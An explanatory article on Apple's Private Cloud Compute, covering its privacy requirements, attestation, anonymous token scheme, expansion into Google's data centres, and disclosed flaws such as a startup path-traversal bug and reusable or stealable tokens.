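# Apple Private Cloud Compute: its privacy guarantees and how outsiders have tested them

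## Why cloud AI exposes user data, and what Apple promised

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the server system behind Apple Intelligence, Apple's generative AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Small models on the device handle lighter work. When a request needs a larger model than the device can run, the device sends it to PCC. Apple announced the system in June 2024 and promised that nobody but the user, not even Apple staff, could see or keep what the user sent. It also promised that outsiders could check this.

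Apple already ran services whose contents it could not read. In iMessage, the sender's phone encrypts a message so that only the recipient's devices can decrypt it. This is end-to-end encryption, and it works because Apple's servers only have to deliver the message. To summarise an email, however, a server running a language model needs the email's text as input, so the text has to be readable somewhere in the data centre. In *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the design, Apple's engineers conceded that complete end-to-end encryption was therefore "not an option".

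Homomorphic encryption could in principle avoid this problem, because it lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. But the security consultancy Trail of Bits, in its review of the announcement, *PCC* (2024), judged that the technique did not scale to large language models, so Apple still needed the plain text. Apple does use cryptography with a similar aim for narrow lookups, such as fetching a ready-made emoji without learning what the user typed.

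Most cloud AI services give the server access to everything users send and rely on company rules to limit the harm. Apple's first complaint is that researchers generally cannot verify that a provider follows its own rules, such as a promise not to log prompts. The provider may also struggle to keep that promise. Apple's example is a load balancer, a machine at the edge of a data centre that spreads incoming traffic across many servers. Load balancers often remove the encryption that protected the traffic as it crossed the internet. If engineers turn on extra logging to investigate a fault, the machine may accidentally record thousands of users' requests.

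Apple also objects that cloud providers rarely publish what software their servers run. Even if a service used only open source code, a phone or browser would have no widely deployed way to confirm that the server was running an unaltered copy of it.

Administrators can also expose user data. They need powerful remote access to keep a large service running during outages, and it is very hard to limit that access while they are using it. An administrator backing up a failing server may copy user data by accident. Ransomware gangs try to steal administrators' credentials because one login gives broad access.

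Apple answered with five requirements for PCC:

1. Stateless computation: the servers use personal data only to answer the request it came with, show it to nobody else, and keep none of it after replying.
2. Enforceable guarantees: technical limits, and not company policy, hold the privacy promises in place, and no promise depends on an outside component such as that load balancer.
3. No privileged runtime access: Apple's administrators have no interface that gets round the privacy protections, even in an outage.
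4. Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after one chosen user's data without attempting a broad attack on the whole system, which defenders would be likely to notice.
5. Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the working servers run the same software they inspected.

Most of the five requirements directly address the complaints. Non-targetability assumes that someone will eventually break into a server. Apple's threat model includes an attacker with physical access and enough skill to extract data while a machine is processing it, and the requirement is meant to stop that attacker from choosing whose data to take. All five are design goals, so the announcement alone could not show that Apple had met them. Apple repeated them unchanged in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the June 2026 post that announced the system's extension to Google's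 data centres.

### One request, from device to reply

Apple's design post outlines the protocol for handling a request, such as when someone opens a long email on a Mac and clicks Summarize. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on the user's side and confirmed that Macs and iPhones use this protocol, though with deviations in how the system handles its credentials.

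1. Software on the Mac determines that the local model cannot do the job. It assembles a request from the text of the email, the name of the model it needs and a few settings.
2. The Mac asks PCC for servers that are likely to be free. Apple calls these servers PCC nodes. The Mac receives a short list and checks that each node is genuine and runs software that Apple has made public.
3. The Mac encrypts the request so that only those nodes can open it, and attaches a credential that shows it may use the service without showing whose it is.
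4. A relay that another company runs forwards the request and hides the Mac's internet address from Apple. Apple's gateway checks the credential and passes the request on, still encrypted.
5. One node decrypts the request, runs the model and produces the summary.
6. The summary travels back to the Mac, and the node deletes the email and the reply.

Only the nodes ever hold readable text. Apple draws a trust boundary around them that excludes everything else, including the relay, the gateway and the load balancers. A load balancer that logs too much would record only ciphertext and a little routing information. According to its privacy page of September 2026, Apple still learns the approximate size of each request and response, the features involved and the time taken, but it says it cannot link these to an account.

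### How a phone can tell what a server is running

Encryption protects the email only until it reaches the node, which has to decrypt it. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete what it has read. Deletion depends on the node's software, so the user's privacy depends on which software the node runs and whether the phone can check this remotely.

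The phone checks what software a node is running through attestation. The node first takes measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of its software. A mathematical function turns all the bytes of a program into one short string, and changing a single bit of the program gives a different string. The node's hardware then signs a statement that reports the measurements to the phone. The phone checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of acceptable ones, which in PCC's case is a public log of Apple's releases. It encrypts the request to that node's key if the measurements match and sends nothing if they don't.

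This would be useless if an intruder could copy the node's keys to another machine. Apple keeps them in the Secure Enclave, a separate processor inside its chips, and the main system cannot extract them. An Apple engineer said in *「プライバシーとセキュリティ」グループラボ* (2026), Apple's English-language question-and-answer session for developers, that rogue software on a node would change the attestation and users' devices would automatically reject the node.

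Attestation lets a node prove which software release it is running, but not whether that release leaks data. Someone has to examine the release to find that out.

Apple did not invent these methods. Cloud companies sell attestation as part of confidential computing, a set of hardware techniques that shield data in use from the machine's operator. bitboom's *Three Pillars of Private Cloud Compute* (2025), a short technical explainer, summarizes confidential computing as hardware isolation plus a measured and attested startup. The usual product is a confidential virtual machine. A provider divides one physical server into several virtual machines for different customers, and host software manages them. Ordinarily, that software can read any customer's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the host never gets, and attests to the software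 inside.

The host and the provider's administrators remain, however, and the customer's attestation typically does not cover the host's software. A hostile host that cannot read memory can still observe side channels, which are indirect traces, such as timing, that reveal secrets.

A PCC node on Apple silicon is an entire physical server that Apple builds only for this purpose, and the attestation covers all the code on it. Its operating system is a cut-down one based on iOS and macOS. A confidential virtual machine isolates the data from the administrator, whereas Apple removed most of the administrator's tools, so the node has no remote shell, interactive debugger or general-purpose logging.

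There is a price for this. Intel or AMD can vouch for a confidential virtual machine that some other company operates, so a customer has two parties to play against each other. On Apple silicon, Apple designs the chip, signs the software, certifies the node and runs the data centre. The phone is checking Apple's statement against Apple's key. An outside observer monitors the inspection of new servers, which helps, but it is a procedure and not a second signature. The hardware side is also thinly documented. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports finding little public information on how Apple brought confidential computing to its own chips. (The newer nodes in Google's data centres do use confidential virtual machines, with attestations from two independent vendors.)

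### What leaves the device

Dittmar and colleagues checked whether each Apple Intelligence feature contacted PCC on macOS 15.4, released in spring 2025. Few users would guess which ones did. Proofreading a text, rewriting it and making it sound friendlier all ran on the Mac. Text was sent to PCC when users asked to summarise it, extract key points or turn it into a list or table, or when they typed an instruction in their own words. In Mail, the local model wrote the automatic preview summaries, while PCC handled smart replies and the summaries that users asked for. Generating images, making custom emoji and cleaning up photos ran locally.

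One passage in the paper goes further and states that once a user enables Apple Intelligence, all their emails go to a PCC node. This conflicts with the paper's feature-by-feature results, which list the automatic previews as processed locally and seem more reliable.

Dittmar and colleagues found that the Mac's software made this choice without notifying the user and offered no setting to use local models only. Many people never chose to turn on Apple Intelligence either. According to *Apple Intelligence MDM Restrictions*, a guide by Ladchartabi from the device-management vendor trio.so, Apple has turned it on by default on supported devices since iOS 18.3 and macOS 15.3.

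iOS 27 and Apple's other 2026 releases did not add the missing setting. In a June 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, *Apple Intelligence Management*, somebody asked whether an organisation could allow Apple Intelligence on the device while blocking the cloud. An Apple product manager replied that Apple offers no way to do this, though organisations can turn off individual features that may use PCC. Ladchartabi's later guide describes much the same situation. Administrators of company devices can force dictation and translation to stay on the device and can block many features one at a time, but some features have no control.

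Apple has improved its notice to users for a few features. In July 2026, Ryan Christoffel reported in 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* that Apple had begun asking permission before certain features send data to Google Cloud. The prompt appeared for shape generation in Apple's iWork apps on iOS 26 and for similar features in its Freeform app on iOS 27. For everything else, users can turn on the "Apple Intelligence & PCC Report" in the privacy settings and export a file of the requests that went to PCC. But users have to know to look for this report, and it doesn't warn them before they click Summarize.

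Apple has since moved some work from devices to the cloud. Image Playground, its image generator, ran locally in the 2025 tests, but by September 2026 Apple's privacy page used it as its example of a feature that sends the user's description to PCC. In its June 2026 overview of its new models, Apple listed two that run on devices and three that run on PCC. AFM 3 Cloud is the general-purpose model, and ADM 3 Cloud creates and edits images. AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles the hardest tasks, such as complex reasoning and using other software tools, and is the one that runs on NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud.

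These models power a rebuilt Siri, photo editing and many other features. Cult of Mac describes a Home app that writes text descriptions of security camera recordings and lets the owner search them in ordinary language, using both the device and PCC. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms, captured a new table of contents for Apple's PCC Security Guide, with chapters on camera video, speech synthesis, visual lookup and software agents. The entry for the agent that handles conversations mentions "bounded cross-request state", which apparently means that some information now survives from one request to the next within a conversation. The 2024 wording was stricter and said that a node keeps nothing once it has returned the response.

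Outside developers gained access to PCC in June 2026. Apps had no public way to call it when Dittmar and colleagues did their work, so the researchers had to disable a Mac's security protections to build a chatbot on it. According to Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute*, a developer must now belong to the App Store Small Business Program, have fewer than two million first-time downloads and hold a specific permission from Apple. A developer who outgrows these limits has six months to switch to an alternative.

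The service is free for those who qualify. Apple (2026) showed in a session at its 2026 developer conference that developers can switch an app from the local model to the PCC model by changing one line of code. The PCC model accepts about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, compared with 4,000 to 8,000 for the local model. Each user has a daily limit, which is higher with a paid iCloud+ subscription. Apple counts requests against the user's iCloud account, and the presenter did not explain how this fits with a design meant to keep requests separate from identities.

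Gruber (2026), who writes the blog Daring Fireball, concluded that PCC was for now mainly a feature for Apple's own Siri. He took the lack of a paid tier as a sign that Apple was worried about meeting demand from Siri users alone. Numeric Citizen, who quoted him in *Apple First, Devs Later* (2026), expected the limits to change soon.

Third-party access also makes it harder for users to know which promises apply. The same programming interface can send requests to models from companies such as Anthropic or Google, and Apple's engineers told developers that PCC's guarantees do not cover those models. When an app uses PCC, the guarantees cover only what happens on the node. The app has both the user's text and the answer, and its developer decides what it does with them.

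## Keeping no data and giving administrators no way in

The first requirement in Apple's design post is stateless computation, which means a node may use personal data only for the request it came with. No one but the user may see the data, not even Apple staff while the node is processing it. The node may not keep any of it afterwards, including in logs or debugging records.

Trail of Bits noted that the first condition could hold for running a model but not for training one, because training retains data. Apple's post mentioned only running models. On its privacy page of September 2026, Apple still says that PCC processes data only to fulfil the request. Separately, Apple says there that it may gather aggregate trends about the content that Apple Intelligence processes if users have chosen to share device analytics. It says the techniques it uses avoid collecting any individual's content.

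Newer features fit less well with the third condition. The "bounded cross-request state" in Apple's 2026 Security Guide belongs to a component called the Multi-Turn Agent. According to the contents list that ConductAtlas captured, this component runs conversations over a persistent connection. This most likely means that a node keeps the earlier turns while the connection is open and drops them when it closes. The privacy page makes no exception for this.

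These guarantees are hard to test from outside. Dittmar and colleagues found that replies did not depend on earlier inputs, but a server could store a copy of every email without the copies affecting its answers. The way Apple built the node is better evidence.

### What the hardware enforces and what the software has to do

Some of the node's protections work even if its programs have bugs. Others need a program to do its job correctly.

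The first kind begins at startup. Under Secure Boot, each stage checks Apple's signature on the next stage before running it. The node then runs only programs that appear in a trust cache, a list of permitted code that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the node is running. The node also cannot generate new executable code in memory, the way a web browser does when it compiles JavaScript. An attacker who gets data onto the node therefore has no straightforward way to run it as a program. The model files have similar integrity protection.

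Rebooting a node makes the data it wrote to disk unreadable, even if no program deleted it. At every reboot, the Secure Enclave makes a new random key for the volume where the node writes data. It never stores that key permanently, so after the next reboot nobody can decrypt what the node had written. This is probably the strongest part of the deletion promise, but it takes effect only at a reboot, and Apple's post doesn't specify how often nodes reboot. If a program wrote part of an email to disk by mistake, the text could stay there until the next reboot.

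Between reboots, deletion depends on the software. The process that runs the model deletes a request's data when the request is complete. In case a bug leaves something behind, the node periodically recycles the address spaces that handle user data, discarding a program's whole working memory and starting afresh. Apple's post doesn't say how often this happens. The hardware helps only indirectly, by ensuring that the program that deletes the data is one Apple signed and published, so that researchers can look for mistakes in it.

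A malicious user might also send the node a request that triggers a bug in the code that reads it, then spy on other people's requests. Apple wrote the software that controls and dispatches inference in Swift, a language that prevents many common memory errors. The first processing of each request happens in a separate address space, so a successful attack on that code doesn't immediately give access to everything else. Sandboxing restricts what each program can access, and the processor checks cryptographic tags on memory pointers to catch tampering.

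The 2026 guide extends this approach to pictures and video, which PCC must now handle for features such as searchable security camera recordings. A dedicated worker decodes the compressed files into pixels and is isolated from the programs that use those pixels. The isolation is sensible because media decoders are complicated and have a long history of security bugs.

The guide also lists an agent that coordinates tools across several PCC nodes, which check one another's attestations on behalf of the user's device. This doesn't break Apple's 2024 promise, which already allowed more than one node to process a request. But every extra node has to delete its own copy of the data, and the device relies on one node to have checked the next.

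### Running a server without logging in to it

Apple left the remote shell and the debugger out of PCC nodes and made the nodes unable to enter Developer Mode, the setting that permits debugging on other Apple devices. The restrictions on code would also stop anyone who found a way in from loading their own debugging tools.

Apple still has to know whether its servers are working, so its engineers specify in advance which log entries and measurements may leave a node. Several independent layers of review check these for user data. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a program called splunkloggingd filters the logs that a node can emit.

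This is weaker enforcement than the random disk keys. The software can block a field that nobody approved, but reviewers have to recognise which fields are sensitive. If they approve a sensitive one by mistake, the software will let it leave the node.

Apple can also still manage nodes remotely in some ways. The guide's 2026 contents list includes "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities", and a separate chapter covers settings that Apple can change while a node is running. These capabilities may well be compatible with the ban on interactive debugging, but they mean that a node's behaviour depends on its configuration as well as its code. A researcher found a serious flaw in how nodes handled configuration.

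### CVE-2026-20685: a flaw at startup

Drinor Selmanaj found the flaw using Apple's research tools, which run PCC software in a virtual machine. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) identifies him as the founder of the security company Sentry. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-20685.

The flaw was in darwin-init, the program that sets up a node during startup. As Selmanaj explains in Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), darwin-init fetches the node's configuration, then downloads, unpacks and installs the packages that hold the operating system and its services. It runs as root, the account with the broadest rights on the system. When it unpacked some kinds of archive, it didn't check the file paths inside them, so a malicious archive could put files where they didn't belong. This is a well-known type of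 bug called path traversal.

A check of the package configuration might have caught the problem, but the function meant to perform it was empty in the published source code. A second check, on the integrity of each package, was optional.

The bug was worse because darwin-init writes to the disk before the services that enforce the node's normal restrictions have started. The attacker's files are already there when those services start, and a service that reads its settings from one of those files will use the attacker's settings. Selmanaj used this to change the settings for splunkloggingd, the program that is supposed to filter the logs, so that the node sent its telemetry (operating logs and measurements) to a server he controlled.

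Code signing didn't stop this attack, because every program on the node was genuine. The random disk keys didn't stop it either, apparently because the restart at the end of setup affects only the programs and not the Secure Enclave. A full reboot would have erased the planted file, but it would also have run darwin-init again and given the attacker another chance.

A user's phone could not have detected the change through attestation. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the measurements covered the approved software but not the files on the writable volume that could influence it. The Apple engineer correctly told developers that rogue software would change the attestation, but this attack did not require rogue software.

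#### What leaked, and to whom

The redirected telemetry described requests without containing their text. In Selmanaj's tests it included:

- identifiers for the app and for the request, and the type of work
- data on how the system grouped devices
- the number of tokens going in and coming out
- timings, such as the delay before the first token of a reply.

The input token count reveals roughly how long a prompt was. Cyber Security News also reports that Apple's source code marks some of this metadata as unsuitable for public logging. None of the published accounts shows prompts or replies leaking. ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) states that they did not leak, but it is an automated summary and so a weak source.

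Some of the leaked data resembles the size and timing data that Apple's privacy page allows the company to collect, but the leaked records were more detailed and went to an outsider. ThreatCluster suggests that the records could help fingerprint users. That seems plausible if someone could combine them with other information, but Selmanaj's reported tests did not identify any real person.

The attack would have required "a privileged network position", according to Apple's entry in the catalogue of MITRE (2026). This probably means an insider, or an intruder who had already got into the data centre's network and could interfere with what a node downloads. A stranger on the internet could not have done it, but that is only limited reassurance because insiders are among the main people PCC is supposed to keep out.

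Selmanaj tested only in the virtual environment, not on a working PCC server. His result shows that the software was vulnerable, but not whether other defences in Apple's data centres would have blocked the attack. When the catalogue entry appeared in May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

CISA also scored the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10, which counts as medium. (Cyber Security News attributes the score to Apple, but the MITRE entry lists it as CISA's.) The score looks low because CISA rated the effect on integrity, meaning an attacker's ability to alter the system, as none, although Selmanaj showed that he could write files as root. The rating fits Apple's brief description, which mentions only a leak. If CISA had rated the effect on integrity as high, as it did for confidentiality, the standard formula would have given 8.1.

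Apple appears to have taken the flaw seriously. It paid Selmanaj $150,000, the most its 2024 bounty list offered for exposing sensitive user information from a privileged network position. Apple fixed the bug in PCC release 5E290.3 by improving how the software validates paths. Its description of the fix mentions no change to attestation. If the measurements still leave out writable configuration files, a phone could not detect another bug of this type either.

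### PCC in Google's data centres

Apple designed all the mechanisms described so far for servers it builds and runs itself. In June 2026 it extended PCC to Google Cloud, where its most demanding model runs on other companies' chips. Apple's own servers remain in use, and InfoQ (2026) calls the change an expansion, not a migration. The companies had not disclosed which of Google's regions were involved.

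The new nodes combine hardware from three vendors. The Intel processors use Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. The model runs on graphics processors from NVIDIA, whose Blackwell generation has its own confidential computing features. Google contributes Titan, a security chip that helps verify that a server started with the right firmware. According to Google Cloud, the companies jointly engineered the open-source host software that manages the virtual machines.

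Because a hostile host could still exploit side channels, Apple says it doesn't rely on the virtual machine's isolation alone. It treats everything from the firmware and the host's operating system up to the application as software that could compromise the user's privacy, so all of it is subject to the same rules on public inspection and administrator access. Apple also controls the PCC software, and its devices will trust only versions it has approved. Google can't install its own version, even if it owns the building and the servers.

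Apple has carried over much of the software design. A dedicated process reads the incoming network data for each request, and the node frequently replaces the shared programs that run the model. These servers have no Secure Enclave, so Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. An attacker who broke into the program that reads requests would still have to get into that virtual machine to reach the keys.

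Apple now also keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, which makes it harder to slip in an unlisted server. A root of trust is the chip or key on which all the other signatures ultimately rest. On Apple silicon, Apple supplies the only one, but on Google Cloud hardware, software attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised depends on at least two from independent vendors.

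The second root is an improvement because an attacker who can forge one vendor's signatures, or a vendor that wanted to cheat, would still need to defeat the other vendor's. Forgery is a practical concern. In 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and can recover the keys behind Intel TDX's attestations. With those keys, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. A second signature from another vendor, together with the hardware ledger, should make it much harder to pass off such a machine as a PCC node.

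But the extra vendors don't protect the data the way they protect the attestation. A request has to be readable inside both the Intel processor and the NVIDIA one, so a bad enough flaw in either could expose it, however many companies had vouched for the machine. A ledger also can't show what somebody later does to a properly listed server. Google's staff have physical access to these machines, and Apple's announcement doesn't explain in detail how Apple would detect tampering by a staff member.

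Outsiders also have little public documentation to work from when they examine the new hardware. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that this limited a lengthy effort to reverse-engineer NVIDIA's confidential computing. Apple's own chips are also poorly documented, so the move doesn't clearly make this problem worse, but it does give researchers another such system to understand.

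The Google nodes seem better protected against a dishonest attestation but more exposed to hardware flaws and physical attacks. Users who mainly distrust Apple gain from having other vendors involved, while those who trust Apple but fear an attack inside the data centre probably have more to worry about than before.

Some of these protections may also not be running yet. Apple said in June that the Google system would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview, and it does not appear to have announced since then that the set is complete. In July, 9to5Mac found the prompt about sending data to Google Cloud in released iWork apps, so some data may have gone there in the meantime, although the prompt alone doesn't establish that those requests used PCC.

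Apple promised to update its Security Guide later in 2026 to cover the Google system. The contents list that ConductAtlas captured has no chapter named for Google Cloud. ConductAtlas recorded no change to the guide between its August capture and its check on 21 October.

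## Preventing attacks on a chosen user

A node's protections could fail through another software bug or a physical attack like TEE.fail. Apple's fourth requirement, non-targetability, limits what an attacker would gain. Someone who controls a few nodes must not be able to direct a particular person's requests to those nodes.

Apple contrasts PCC with an ordinary cloud service, where every application server holds credentials for the whole database. Breaking into one server lets an intruder look up any user, even one who isn't using the service at the time. A PCC node has no such database, and an intruder there gets only the requests that the node can decrypt. Apple's remaining task is to stop the intruder from influencing whose requests those are. It calls its measures for doing so "target diffusion".

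Trail of Bits wrote in 2024 that nobody had applied the idea to machine learning before, and noted that it also reduces the harm from hardware flaws that leak data. Such flaws are hard to rule out in any chip.

### Hiding who sent the request

An attacker who took over PCC's load balancers could send a victim's requests to a compromised node, but only if something in those requests identified the victim. The most obvious identifier is the device's IP address, which the Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP) relay removes. The device encrypts its message for Apple and sends it to the relay, whose operator can see the device's address but can't read the message. The relay then forwards the message from its own address, so Apple doesn't receive the device's. *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a security study from Ohio State University, lists Cloudflare and Fastly among the relay operators.

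To steer traffic by IP address, an attacker would have to break into both the relay and Apple's load balancer. Dittmar and colleagues point out that the protection also depends on Apple and the relay operator not exchanging addresses. A phone cannot check this, so users have to trust both companies, which is a weaker protection than the technical enforcement Apple promises elsewhere.

A relay also needs many users to hide any one of them. Cloudflare's *Privacy Gateway*, a post about the company's own OHTTP service, explains that if only one person used such a relay, the server would know that every request came from that person. This shouldn't matter much overall for PCC, which serves hundreds of millions of users, although presumably fewer people send requests to a rarely used model.

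Apple also keeps personal information about the user or device out of a request's metadata, the part that the load balancers can read. The metadata contains only the sender's anonymous credential and the context needed to route the request to the right model.

### Proving eligibility without giving a name

Apple needs that credential because running PCC is expensive and it wants to keep strangers and heavy abusers out. An ordinary login would do the job, but it would attach an account to every request. Apple instead uses a version of Privacy Pass, an internet standard for anonymous credentials, with two kinds of token:

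1. The device contacts Apple's Identity Service directly, without the relay, and proves that it is eligible. The service issues a token granting token (TGT) for that user and device.
2. The device sends the TGT through the relay to a separate Token Granting Service and gets back a batch of one-time tokens (OTTs). Zhou and colleagues found that a device tries to keep about 50 in stock.
3. For each request, the device attaches one OTT where Apple's gateway can check it. It puts the TGT inside the encrypted request, where only a node can read it.

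In the first step Apple knows who is asking, but it can't recognise the TGT later because it issues the token with a blind signature, which is a signature on something the signer can't see. A common comparison is an official who signs the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the document inside, and the official can later confirm the signature without having seen the document before.

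The arithmetic is short. In the RSA system, Apple has a public modulus N, a public exponent e and a secret exponent d. It signs a number m by computing mᵈ, with all calculations done modulo N. To get a blind signature, the device picks a random number r and sends Apple m × rᵉ. Apple raises this to the power d. Because the exponents e and d cancel out, the result is mᵈ × r. The device divides by r and is left with mᵈ, a normal signature on m. Apple has only handled m × rᵉ, and since r was random, that number reveals nothing about m. Even with complete records of who asked for a signature and when, Apple couldn't match a TGT to the request that produced it. (The real scheme hashes and pads the token before this step.)

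The Token Granting Service also uses blind signatures for OTTs. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Apple added this second stage because a TGT could act as an identifier. If a device openly attached the same TGT to every request for days, the gateway could group those requests, even without knowing the user's name. Using a new OTT for each request avoids this.

| | TGT | OTT |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | Identity Service | Token Granting Service |
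| Intended use | Obtaining OTTs, over and over | One request |
| Lifetime in tests | At least several days | About 12 hours |
| Goes to | Token Granting Service and the node | Gateway and, apparently, the node |

Neither kind of token contains an expiry date. A token expires when the key that signed it does, so many people's tokens expire at the same time. Intended or not, this benefits privacy, because a precise date on each token could help tell users apart.

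The Token Granting Service receives the same TGT repeatedly, so it can count how many OTTs an anonymous device has drawn and refuse to issue more. Dittmar and colleagues were able to make about 1,000 requests a day with one TGT. They also hit a second limit that disabled a TGT for one to two months, once after only 400 consecutive requests in a day.

Apple may use similar counting for the daily limits on third-party apps, but that wouldn't explain the higher limit for iCloud+ subscribers, since a blindly signed token carries no account details. Apple could sign subscribers' tokens with a different key, but that would leave each user fewer others to hide among.

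### Encrypting to a few nodes

The user's device encrypts each request only to the short list of nodes that the load balancer returns. If every node could decrypt every request, an attacker with one compromised node could read any request they intercepted. The load balancer receives no information that identifies the user, so it can't give a chosen user a list full of compromised nodes.

As an invented example of how much this helps, suppose that PCC has 10,000 nodes, that a device encrypts each request to 50 of them chosen at random, and that an attacker controls one node. That node holds a usable key for 50 in every 10,000 requests on average, or 0.5%. If a user sends 100 requests, the probability that the node holds a usable key for none of them is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so there is about a 39% chance that it holds one for at least one request.

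A node can hold a key to a request without receiving it. If only one of the 50 nodes does the work and the load is even, the bad node has a 1 in 10,000 chance of handling any given request, or about a 1% chance of handling at least one of 100. To exploit the full 39% chance of holding a key, the attacker would also have to capture encrypted requests on their way to other nodes. With ten bad nodes, the chance of holding a key to at least one of the 100 requests rises to more than 99%, and the chance of handling at least one rises to nearly 10%.

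The attacker can't choose the victim in any of these cases, but anyone may be exposed by chance. Target diffusion doesn't make the exposed text anonymous. An email usually contains names, so an attacker who happened to receive their target's email would probably recognise whose it was.

Apple says the load balancer picks the nodes most likely to be ready, so the selection isn't purely random. A bad node that always reported itself as free might get onto more than its share of lists, though it still couldn't single out one user. Apple also considered an attacker who controls both a node and the load balancer. It responds that the selection is "statistically auditable", meaning a biased pattern of choices should show up in the data. Apple doesn't specify in its post who checks this data or how often.

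### Keeping tampered hardware out

Target diffusion works only while few nodes have been tampered with. For example, an attacker who had tampered with half the fleet would handle about half of everyone's requests without having to steer them to particular nodes. Apple therefore also tries to make tampering on that scale very expensive and likely to be discovered.

The checks begin at the factory, where Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates its tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams inspect it again and cross-check data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys, which derive from a unique identifier in its Secure Enclave, only after these checks. A user's device won't send data to a server without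 a valid certificate.

An attacker could try to add a spying chip to a server during shipping. The chip would have to go undetected when the server is compared with the factory records, and the attacker would have to repeat this on many servers to gain much. For servers in Google's data centres, Apple relies partly on its hardware ledger.

Apple has also commissioned recurring audits of this process. They produce SOC 3 reports, a format defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, in which an independent auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a given period. According to Apple's public page about the audits, last updated in July 2026, they cover the PCC Provisioning System, which includes how Apple sets up nodes, keeps verifying them and protects the information inside them.

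Each report covers twelve months, and Apple issues a new one every quarter, so consecutive reports overlap by nine months. The July page listed four reports, for periods ending between July 2025 and April 2026, before Apple announced its move into Google's data centres.

Unlike attestation, the audits provide evidence that people followed the inspection procedure throughout the year. But their scope is narrow. Apple states that the auditor gives no opinion or other assurance about its AI services. The audits apply the institute's criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality, but not its separate criteria for privacy, perhaps because setting up a server doesn't involve user data. Readers could still easily mistake an "independent audit" of Private Cloud Compute for a check on what happens to people's emails.

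### What happened when researchers altered the tokens

Dittmar and colleagues tested the token scheme against the live service, working mainly on a Mac mini. Outsiders can't rebuild Apple's software from the published source, so the researchers had to analyse compiled programs. After observing how the device handled a normal request, they changed its stored tokens in various ways and checked whether PCC still replied.

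Most of the weaknesses they found concern abuse control, meaning Apple's ability to decide who uses the service and how much.

- **Borrowed tokens worked.** PCC replied when the researchers used a TGT, a set of OTTs or both from another Mac. Apple's documentation had stated that the system verified that an OTT came from the accompanying TGT.
- **One-time tokens worked more than once.** The same OTT was good for between two and five requests before it stopped working. The researchers restarted the Mac to rule out a session that had stayed open.
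- **Nobody enforced the signature on the TGT.** PCC accepted a TGT whose signature, type and random number they had all replaced with zeros.
- **One device could collect several TGTs.** The researchers obtained six in a row from the same device and account before Apple's limit stopped them.

PCC did refuse expired OTTs and an all-zero TGT. It also rejected TGTs with the wrong key identifier or the wrong "challenge", a field that names the issuer. But many users' tokens share these values, so including the correct ones doesn't prove that Apple issued the token.

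OTTs may be reusable because used tokens are hard to track. To reject them, the gateway has to keep a record of every token until it expires, which Dittmar and colleagues note is not trivial. If Apple runs many gateways, their records might take time to synchronize. Zhou and colleagues state that an OTT can't be reused, but Dittmar and colleagues tested this by trying to reuse one.

Zhou and colleagues found the likely explanation for the TGT signature behavior in Apple's published code. The node checks the signature, but it rejects a request that fails the check only if a setting is turned on, and it is off by default. In its documentation, Apple said it might use TGT validation against abuse in the future. Requests still need a valid OTT, so skipping TGT validation doesn't open PCC to everyone.

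These weaknesses mostly hurt Apple, which pays for the computing. In a June 2026 conference talk, for example, Dittmar and colleagues reported sending more than 40,000 requests to benchmark Apple's model. They got past the daily limit by using over 60 TGTs gathered from devices in their lab.

Someone who steals a user's tokens can use up that user's PCC allowance. Zhou and colleagues moved tokens from one Mac to another that had used up its own allowance, and the second Mac could immediately use PCC again. When they drained a stolen allowance, the victim's Mac reported only that Apple Intelligence was unavailable. The theft requires malware on the victim's Mac and, in its basic form, a user who approves a request for access to stored credentials. The thief gets the victim's allowance but not their prompts. However, the victim can't cancel a stolen TGT, and the relay hides the thief as it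 does any other user.

Apple treated the theft as a security flaw, paid a bounty and, in macOS 26.2, moved the tokens to storage that ordinary apps can't read. Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* lists the flaw as CVE-2025-43509. Zhou and colleagues consider the fix incomplete, and in April 2026 they reported that Apple was working on further patches. They want Apple to bind each token cryptographically to its rightful user. As a partial measure, they suggest using the Secure Enclave to encrypt the stored tokens. Encryption seems attractive because it would make theft harder without giving Apple's servers any new information about the user.

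#### The salt that links two tokens

Dittmar and colleagues found a privacy weakness. In standard Privacy Pass, each token contains a random number, but in PCC the device computes the OTT's number by hashing the TGT with a salt, an extra value stored with each OTT. Anyone who has the TGT, the salt and the OTT can repeat the calculation and confirm that the two tokens belong together.

Apple limits the danger by giving all three only to the node that processes the request. The gateway and the load balancers don't get the TGT or the salt, so they can't use them to steer anyone's traffic, and target diffusion still holds. But a compromised node could tell which of the requests it handled came from the same device. If one contained the user's name, the attacker could attribute the others to that person.

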